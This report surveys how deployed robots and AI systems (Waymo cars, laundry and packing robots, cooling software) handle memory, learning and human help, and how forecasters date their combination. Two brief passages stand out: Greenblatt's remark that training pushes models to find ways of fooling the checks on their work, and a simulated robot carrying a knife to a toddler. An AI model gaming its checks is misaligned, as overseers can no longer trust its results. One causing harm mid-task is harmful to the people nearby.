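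When the software in a Waymo car is unsure, it sends a question to remote staff and can accept or reject their answer. The staff do not drive the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of staff on duty at about 70 for 3,000 cars in February. How often the staff help was long a secret. For its 2026 report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for the figure, and all of them refused to give it.

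*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California filings for the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. Waymo's fleet drove over 4 million miles a week in February, about 1,300 per car. At the California rate, each car would need help six or seven times a week, so the service is at stage 3 on the four-stage scale.

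A small staff can look after a large fleet only if the cars don't all need help at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But they sent so many confirmation requests at once that replies came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

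Tesla's service is harder to assess. International Business Times Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) reports that about 1,307 Tesla robotaxis are registered in Texas and that each car in the San Francisco Bay Area has a safety supervisor. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* explains that Tesla operates in California under the same kind of permit as a limousine firm, so it doesn't have to file the reports that Waymo does.

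### Robots that fold, pack and load

Weave Robotics' robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Both use π0.6, a model from Physical Intelligence, and both have remote teams that step in when a robot gets stuck. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) published the two companies' own accounts. Ultra reported a full shift in which a robot worked without help 96.4% of the time. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92% autonomy for Weave and a packing rate of 165 items an hour for Ultra.

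A robot that works without help 92% of the time needs 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift, and one that does so 96.4% of the time needs 17. The difference matters most when one person looks after several robots. With ten robots that need help at random times, two or more need it at once 19% of the time if each works alone 92% of the time, and 5% of the time if each works alone 96.4% of the time. The real figure can be much higher because a single event can stop every machine, as the power cut in San Francisco showed.

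Less is documented about humanoid robots at work. Figure AI has raised $1 billion and NEURA Robotics $1.4 billion, but Construction Physics still describes the abilities of robot AI as very limited. In one of the better-documented pilots, Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over about 1,250 hours. It gave zero interventions per shift as a goal but did not report meeting it.

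Robot vacuum cleaners are the most familiar success in homes. Many keep a map of the rooms from one cleaning to the next, which is persistent memory, but vacuuming is too narrow a job to show much about tasks such as opening drawers. When the company 1X opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it told buyers that a remote worker could guide the robot through chores it didn't know.

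### Cooling systems and laboratories

Google's AI software for cooling data centres is one of the systems in daily use that come closest to combining all three abilities. In 2018, Google announced that the software was directly controlling the cooling at several sites. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the best one within safety limits. Google said that energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over several months as the software trained on more data. The software kept a record, improved with use and acted on measured results. But it chose among a limited set of settings, and a building warms so slowly that a five-minute cycle was fast enough.

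Automated laboratories often learn which experiments to try without learning to move better. In 2020, researchers at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. A search algorithm used the results to choose the next mixtures, which soon became much better, but the robot handled the vials the same way throughout.

All these machines act on sensor readings. The stages in the table refer to each machine's own job and not to the full combination of abilities:

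| Machine | What carries over from earlier use | How often people help | Source of the figure | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | Maps and shared software updates | One assisted stop per 206 miles in California | Company's filings with a regulator | 3 |
| Weave's laundry robots | Shared model updates | 8% of the time | Maker | 3 |
| Ultra's packing robots | Shared model updates | 3.6% of one shift | Maker | 3 |
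| Figure's humanoids at BMW | No figure or description | No figure | Maker | 2 or 3 |
| 1X's NEO | No figure or description | Remote guidance for unfamiliar chores | Maker | 3 at best |
| Google's cooling software | Sensor records and retrained models | No figure | Maker, which is also the user | 3 |
| Liverpool's laboratory robot | Results of earlier experiments | No figure | Researchers | 2 |

### How a fleet learns

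The usual way to improve machines in service is a loop that runs through the company's engineers. On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial version of a service, the Pi API, that lets other robot companies run this loop with its models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the process. For a laundry company, one round could go as follows:

1. The robots fold real laundry while software records their attempts, including the moments when a remote worker steps in.
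2. Engineers look for patterns in the failures. If the robots often fail with shirts that are inside out, the engineers collect more demonstrations with such shirts.
3. The company uploads the new data, and Physical Intelligence's servers fine-tune the model.
4. The company tests the new version on its own robots. It should include garments that the old version handled well, since training can cause forgetting.
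5. The company switches its robots to the new version, which can run on Physical Intelligence's servers, so nobody has to install it on each machine.

One early user, Almond, took four days of such rounds to get a robot to smooth the edges of parts used in its own assembly. Nakamura (2026), writing for the Japanese site WirelessWire News, notes that companies must apply to join the trial and still have to connect their robots, test them on site and deal with failures.

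Weave's results give some idea of what a fleet's data can add. When Physical Intelligence used Weave's data in the model's general training as well as in fine-tuning, interventions per load fell by half and missed grasps fell by 42%. Both companies have a commercial interest in these figures, but the figures compare versions of the same model on the same job, which makes them better evidence than a single success rate.

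Waymo's loop has the same structure, but more of the testing happens in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "critic" that evaluates the driving and identifies weaknesses, and a simulator for training and testing the driving software. Waymo (2026) explains that replaying recorded traffic is not enough because the other cars in a recording don't react when the simulated car brakes or swerves.

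Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, although its cars drove 18% more miles. Collisions per mile fell by about 40%. The rate of stops with remote assistance stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Better software may explain part of the fall in collisions, but the share of empty driving and the use of freeways also changed.

A shared update can also leave every car with the same weakness. In May, Waymo stopped its freeway rides because cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to the freeways in July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three cars entered a closed construction area and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The regulator said Waymo had already taken corrective action for similar incidents in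 May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

### When learning on the spot matters

A kitchen robot in such a fleet would probably keep failing to open a drawer that sticks until a new version arrives. A robot that learned on the spot would lift the drawer on Tuesday if lifting it had worked on Monday.

A fleet learns to handle faults that many customers share faster than a single robot would. If a certain fault occurs once in 1,000 hours of work, one robot working eight hours a day would meet it about every four months, while a fleet of 500 would meet it four times a day. But a fault that occurs in only one customer's kitchen has as little influence as one programmer's rejections do at Cursor, and the engineers may never collect data on it. The loop is also too slow for anything that changes before the next update, such as shelves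 that a warehouse rearranges every night.

Some of these problems can be fixed with a stored record, though others, such as a stiff drawer, may need more. When reporters tried Waymo for KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026), the car stopped at a nearby corner instead of the place they had requested. A record of where passengers at that address get in would fix this without any training.

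The Pi API falls between the two kinds of learning. Each company fine-tunes a model on its own data, so a laundry company's examples of unusual garments aren't diluted by another company's examples of parcels. But engineers still have to run the loop, and a single robot can't start one by itself.

### Problems that appear in service

Most of the applications that Physical Intelligence showed in October ran in the cloud, and some had trouble with their network connections. The practice goes back at least to RT-2, which ran in a data centre because it was too large for the computers on Google's robots, according to Lee. If a robot receives commands for one second at a time and the connection drops for three seconds, it has to stand still for at least two. A laundry robot can do that safely, but a car in moving traffic or a robot carrying a hot pan may not be able to.

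Delay also limits what remote staff can do. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 ms for its US staff and 250 ms for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car moves almost 7 metres while a question travels abroad and the answer comes back, even if the person answers instantly. Remote staff can still tell a car which lane is closed, but steering it with this delay would be dangerous. Their advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

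Wear can make a command that used to work fail. The dry cup that needed a grip of 4.9 newtons would need 6.5 if worn fingertips reduced the friction coefficient from 0.4 to 0.3. A policy that learned to grip with 6 newtons would then start dropping cups. A central update may not help if only one robot has worn fingertips. Repairs also need people. In an article by the trade association A3, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, says that once a company has 100 robots in real use, it needs a team ready around the clock.

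In a laboratory, someone resets the scene after a failed attempt, but a robot in service depends on the work itself to provide a fresh start. This is partly why folding and packing suit robots. The next garment arrives anyway, and a robot or a remote worker can shake out a badly folded shirt, whereas nobody can undo a smashed glass. Thirumalai, a Waymo executive, similarly says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that physical AI has no button to "hit refresh".

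Rare accidents are the hardest to test for. If a machine drives n miles without a given kind of accident, statistics can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. So

miles needed without an accident ≈ 3 / highest acceptable rate

In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. To show that a new version is no worse, its cars would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take the whole fleet between three and four weeks at 4 million miles a week. Fatal crashes are rarer, at roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States, so the same test would take more than a year. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count, although miles driven with an earlier version remain useful evidence if little has changed. A single home robot that changed every day would never produce enough evidence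 about any one version.

### Certifying a machine that changes

Safety rules mostly assume that a machine is finished when it leaves the factory. US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 21 questions to Tesla about the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, concerned standards such as those for manual controls. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes how the company judges before deployment whether its software is ready, then checks that judgment against data from the road.

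The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. A maker can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the safety functions separate from the part that learns. For example, a small, fixed controller could cap the kitchen robot's speed and force, while the policy changes freely within those limits.

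The cap would prevent the robot from crushing a hand, but not from carrying a knife to a toddler, as one of the simulated robots did, because that takes little force and breaks no speed limit. To prevent it, the robot has to recognise the situation, which depends on the learned model that keeps changing.

### What promotional videos cannot show

A video doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Suppose a robot needs help once an hour on average, at random times. It has a 37% chance of working for an hour without help, so a company that films ten separate hours has a 99% chance of recording at least one such hour. That video can be genuine and uncut and still make the robot look more reliable than it is.

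Viewers also can't see whether a person is controlling the robot. Experts on a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Living Autonomously* said that many impressive demonstrations still rely on people steering the robot remotely. Speed is easier to check when the maker discloses it, as Physical Intelligence does by labelling its video of an autonomous wheel loader as playing at twice the real speed.

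Even a complete recording of a robot's shift, with every intervention marked, would not show whether the robot was using memory or learning. A robot that opens a drawer smoothly may have learned to do so in that kitchen, or its model may have been trained to do so before installation.

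## What forecasters expect and why they differ

Most public AI forecasts cover only one part of the combination. Some are about whether a robot will manage a particular job, and others are about when AI will match people at office work. Few refer to memory or learning after deployment, so the exact criteria for success in each forecast matter.

### Questions about robots

Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* comes closest to a question about learning. It requires a robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. Metaculus combines many people's predictions into one forecast, which was 45% in October 2025 and 74% in July 2026, when 112 people had contributed.

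Price is no longer the main obstacle. According to Fortune (2026), Unitree's G1 humanoid sells for $13,500, and Bank of America expects the parts of a Chinese-built humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030, down from $35,000 in 2025. How close AI is depends more on what counts as learning from video. Skild's S1 can already copy some tasks after one recording, but a robot could do that with fixed weights and never improve.

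Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* sets a harder standard. Before 2030, a robot must cook at least twenty non-trivial dishes in at least three kitchens that it did not see in training, and fail no more than 1% of the time. The question stood at 26% in July 2025, with 302 forecasters. A copy on Manifold, where people bet play money, stood at 24%.

Twenty dishes are too few to establish such a low failure rate. A robot that spoils one dish in twenty would still cook twenty without a failure 36% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 successful dishes in a row. The test also takes place in unfamiliar kitchens, so a robot gains nothing by remembering where an owner keeps the pans.

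In November 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 56% chance that a robot would pass Steve Wozniak's "Coffee Test" before 2029, though few people had bet on the question. To pass, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

Forecasts of when a general household robot will be developed differ between sites. In December 2025, the Manifold market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gave a 49% chance before 2030. In October 2025, the median date on Metaculus (2024) was August 2032, with a 25% chance before late April 2029. Interpolating between those dates gives about a 30% chance before 2030. The 19-point gap may come from differences in the sites' rules or participants. Only 53 people had contributed to the Metaculus forecast.

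### Questions about general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) includes a physical test, in which the system must assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model Ferrari from human-readable instructions. It must also pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it as an AI. One successful demonstration of each is enough. The median forecast was July 2032 in August 2025 and October 2032 in July 2026. That shift is small compared with the range of the August 2025 forecast, in which the middle half of the probability ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

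The easier version, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, doesn't involve a robot. By July 2026, its median forecast had moved from April 2028 to August 2028. The question with the model car also has a harder conversation test, so the four-year gap between the two medians is not a clean estimate of how much longer robots will take.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

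The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that a system meeting the definition exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The definition excludes physical work, but a system would probably need memory and some way to learn while in use to meet it, because good professionals rely on what they have learned about their clients and colleagues.

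Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes another scenario, "rapid" progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans across both cognitive and physical tasks. In the panel's first surveys, experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The scenario describes the world broadly and doesn't include a specific test that a robot has to pass.

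*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of five groups ranging from economists to AI company employees, suggests that few people expect robots to transform work that soon. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%.

The podcast host Patel (2025) made the forecast most directly about learning during use. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily and quickly as a person. As an example, he imagined an AI video editor that after six months understood his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

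The table shows which of the three abilities each forecast requires. "In practice" means the rule does not mention the ability, but a system would probably need it.

| What has to happen | Forecaster | Forecast, and when it was made | Memory across sessions | Learning in use | Actuator feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot under $20,000 learns tasks from video | Metaculus | 74% before 2030 (July 2026) | No | Only from video | Yes |
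| A robot cooks in three new kitchens | Metaculus | 26% before 2030 (July 2025) | No | No | Yes |
| A robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar house | Manifold | 56% before 2029 (November 2025) | No | No | Yes |
| A reliable, general household robot exists | Metaculus | August 2032 (October 2025) | In practice | Perhaps | Yes |
| Weakly general AI exists | Metaculus | August 2028 (July 2026) | No | No | No |
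| General AI exists and can build a model car | Metaculus | October 2032 (July 2026) | No | No | Yes |
| AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute | 2050, or 2047 for superforecasters (spring 2026) | In practice | In practice | No |
| AI matches the best people at mental and physical work | Experts, reported by Wladawsky-Berger | 23% by 2030 (2025) | In practice | In practice | Yes |
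| AI learns office jobs as people do | Patel | 2032 (June 2025) | Yes | Yes | No |

### Whether AI has to learn on the job

Patel's view comes from more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast. He asked language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them 5 out of 10. When he showed a model his rewrite of a bad paragraph, its next suggestions got better, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. His human editors improved by noticing what he and his audience liked. He concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away.

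Patel compares the use of notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and having the next one play Charlie Parker after reading notes on what went wrong. No number of notes would produce a saxophonist, and the kitchen robot has the same problem with the drawer.

People who think that notes, long contexts and frequent new models are an adequate substitute for continual learning can point out that much office work is already in text. A model can read a client's entire correspondence at the start of each session, and developers can train widely useful lessons into the next release. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, adds that in his experience, once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem stays solved. Patel replies that summaries drop the reasons behind decisions. Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation he had worked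 hard on because the session summary left out why he had made it.

Which side is right depends on how much of a job people can write down. The experiments on software agents support both sides, since context worked better when the next task needed stored facts and weight updates worked better when it needed a general skill.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that agents usually fail for reasons other than a lack of experience. In mid-2025 they could not match a person with three hours to spend on a programming task. He blamed this mostly on poor judgement and confusion, so he thought developers had easier improvements to make first. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, if someone built it into an easy-to-use product.

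Patel (2025) made a different argument in December, based on the leading companies' spending. These companies pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or Excel. He wrote that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. A summary of the essay, *What are we scaling?* (2025), puts his estimate for human-level continual learning at another five to ten years.

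The spending is weaker evidence than he suggests. A company that expected on-the-job learning in three years would still want a model that can use Excel now, because customers will pay for it. The spending does make it unlikely that the companies expected on-the-job learning within a few months.

Patel also expects learning during use to be very valuable once it arrives, because copies of a model could pool what they learn in different jobs. A passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site says the returns would diminish, with the first thousand AI consultants each learning a great deal and the next thousand learning less.

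### Whether the methods already exist

Some people think continual learning is closer than Patel does because researchers have published promising methods that nobody has yet tried at full scale. This is called the "overhang" argument. One example is Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, in which a memory module updates its own weights as the model reads, with larger updates for more unexpected text. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, less than a two-hundredth as many as GPT-3. The same group's later design, Hope, reached 1.3 billion in its largest version trained from scratch. If these methods work as well in a large model, a company could add them to its next model without waiting for a new idea.

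Continual learning may require more than scale. Books and web pages rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving over weeks, so training on them may do little to teach a model to learn that way. Giving users different weights also raises costs, because it makes it harder to process many users' requests together. And if repeated updates damage large models even more than the small ones in the experiments on facts, companies will need better methods as well as more computing power.

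Greenblatt describes the gap as one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and updating on it, which resembles reinforcement learning. Current models are worse at two parts of this:

- **Judging their own work:** They need to tell whether they succeeded, even when training pushes them to find ways of fooling the check.
- **Learning from few examples:** They get much less out of each attempt than a person does.

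He estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, while training runs would soon use 10²⁷, about 3,300 times as many. If AI learned as much as people do from the same amount of computation, a model trained at that scale should be far beyond human ability. He infers that AI either learns less from each example or needs more computation per example. He expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job.

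A co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, gave even odds in his own reply to Patel that AI would be able to learn flexibly in use by the end of 2028. He and Patel largely agreed about near-term progress but differed over what happens once AI can do the work of the best programmers. The co-author expected such AI to speed up research enough to bring discoveries that seem likely in 2032 forward to 2028.

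*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that this would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. The argument is harder to apply to robots, because physical actions such as opening a drawer still take several seconds even if faster research produces better learning methods.

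Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed are less impressed by existing models but equally confident that the problem is solvable. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, and the two have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In the interview published by Sequoia Capital, Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because, under the big world hypothesis, no prepared training set could cover everything an agent will meet. They want to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain.

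Some forecasters expect the ideas behind continual backpropagation to solve catastrophic forgetting, but the best-known results for that algorithm concern loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things. A large model that learned for months without losing old abilities would be much stronger evidence for their view.

### Why many roboticists expect slower progress

Someone could accept all the optimistic arguments about learning and still expect robots to take a long time. Brooks argues that getting a technology to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work at first and satisfying a few dozen customers. He gives the example of a Waymo ride that left him somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. He considers humanoid robots that replace manual workers one of the two biggest subjects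 of current hype.

Brooks also predicted in January 2018 that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030. He gave the same earliest date for an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, meaning one whose days do not repeat each other. The second prediction comes unusually close to describing a combination of memory and learning, though it does not require a robot to do useful work.

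Professional forecasters give similar reasons for caution about manual jobs. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental because they use a lot of energy, move slowly, cost too much and have immature perception and dexterity, though he thinks they could eventually automate almost anything. Yann Riviere points out that replacing 7 million workers would take a lot of robots, however capable they were. But another forecaster expects real effects soon because so many companies are trying to automate this work.

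The optimists' best reply is that robots now use the same kind of model that improved so quickly in software. That could speed up progress in planning and recognition, but it would help less with worn fingertips, sensors that cannot detect a slip, or accidents that happen once in a million attempts.

### How well recent forecasts have held up

Recent forecasts of AI software progress were mostly too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

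In spring 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, added a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics even more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These famous unsolved problems each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not formally validated the proof.

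The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has a comparatively good record. Todd cites its estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 people who forecast AI progress in 2025. They made some errors, including overestimating gains on tests of programming and AI research.

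If the same 70% to 90% applied to flexible learning, the author's date of late 2028 would move to between mid-2029 and mid-2030. But that range comes from other milestones, and nobody has shown that learning in use follows the same schedule. Accurate forecasts of software benchmarks are also weak evidence about robots. During 2025, while software progressed faster than expected, the odds on Manifold that a reliable and general household robot would be developed before 2030 fell from 67% to 49%.

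Few predictions from AI companies about continual learning are specific enough to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 interview with Patel that continual learning might not be needed for most of AI's economic value, and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. By late 2026, Anthropic's products relied on notes and long contexts with frozen weights, which is consistent with his first claim. The second could still come true by early 2028.

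In 2025, two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told Patel that by the end of 2026 a person should be able to hand an agent the whole job of doing their taxes. This forecast is about using software, and an agent could meet it without getting better at taxes from one year to the next.

Two less ambitious predictions have fared well. Patel expected companies to release a broken early version of continual learning long before a humanlike one. *AI 2027* described developers retraining a model on real-world work every week, and eventually every day. By March 2026, Cursor was updating Composer more than once a day, though only for one narrow product. Every user got the same weights, so an AI video editor trained this way would not learn Patel's own preferences.

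### Combining three forecasts

A forecast for each ability does not determine the forecast for all three. Suppose that by some date the chances are 0.8 for persistent memory, 0.6 for continual learning and 0.5 for actuator feedback, each at a useful level. If the three are independent, the chance of having all of them is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

Without that assumption, the chance can be anywhere in the range

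max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ chance of all three ≤ min(a, b, c)

where a, b and c are the separate chances. With these numbers, the range runs from 0 to 0.5. The top is 0.5 because the combination cannot be more likely than its least likely part. The bottom is 0 because the chances of missing each ability are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. They add up to 1.1, so in the worst case at least one ability is missing in every possible future.

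The three probably rise and fall together to some extent. Better general models can help with all of them, faster chips reduce both the cost of training and the delay in control, and AI that speeds up research could bring several advances at once. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose AI progress has an even chance of being fast or slow, and the abilities are independent within each case:

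| AI progress | Memory | Learning | Feedback | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Slow | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.80** | **0.60** | **0.50** | **0.35** |

The separate chances are the same as before, but the chance of all three rises from 0.24 to 0.35, so a forecaster who multiplies the averages would be too pessimistic.

The three capabilities may not advance together. If saved notes give AI enough memory for office work, companies have less reason to develop models that learn by updating their weights, which robots may need more than office assistants do. A rule requiring every new set of weights to pass a safety test could also delay learning in robots without affecting chatbots' memory.

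Combining the abilities may also be difficult. The 0.35 figure includes futures in which one machine remembers, another learns and a third uses feedback well. If engineers had a 70% chance of then combining these abilities in one reliable machine by the same date, the figure would fall back to about 0.24.

If persistent memory, continual learning and direct feedback from actuators each have an even chance of arriving by 2030, and the three are independent, the chance that all arrive by then is one in eight. For the combination to have an even chance, each ability would need a chance of about 79%. The median date for the combination is therefore later than the median date for any single ability, unless the abilities arrive together or one is so far behind that it alone sets the date.

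### How the meaning of "practical" moves the date

Forecasts can differ by more than a decade depending on the task. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was March 2027 for a machine that matches a kindergartner at building with LEGO, and July 2041 for a robot that can change a baby's nappy. Both tasks need hands and sensors, but a mistake while changing a nappy could hurt the baby.

Forecasts also differ in how much proof they require. Making one cup of coffee in a strange house, or one model car, is stage 2 on the four-stage scale. A household robot that customers can leave unattended for months is stage 4. Brooks's argument is mostly about the gap between these stages, so he could agree with Manifold's traders about the coffee and still expect useful household robots to arrive much later.

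Forecasts also differ on how many humanoid robots there will be. Fortune reports that Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, which at steady growth makes about 2.4 million over the five years for all purposes. The 23 forecasters in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected sales of 3.47 million before 2031 for household work alone. Both forecasts can be right only if shipments grow much faster early in the period than a steady rate implies.

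Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that rate, production would reach about 16 million in 2030, 13 times Bank of America's figure. Growth that fast rarely lasts, and Epoch AI expects production to lag even if robots suddenly become much more capable.

These figures count machines sold, regardless of what the machines can do. If every humanoid in Bank of America's forecast for 2030 went to a different American home, fewer than 1% of the country's roughly 130 million households would get one that year.
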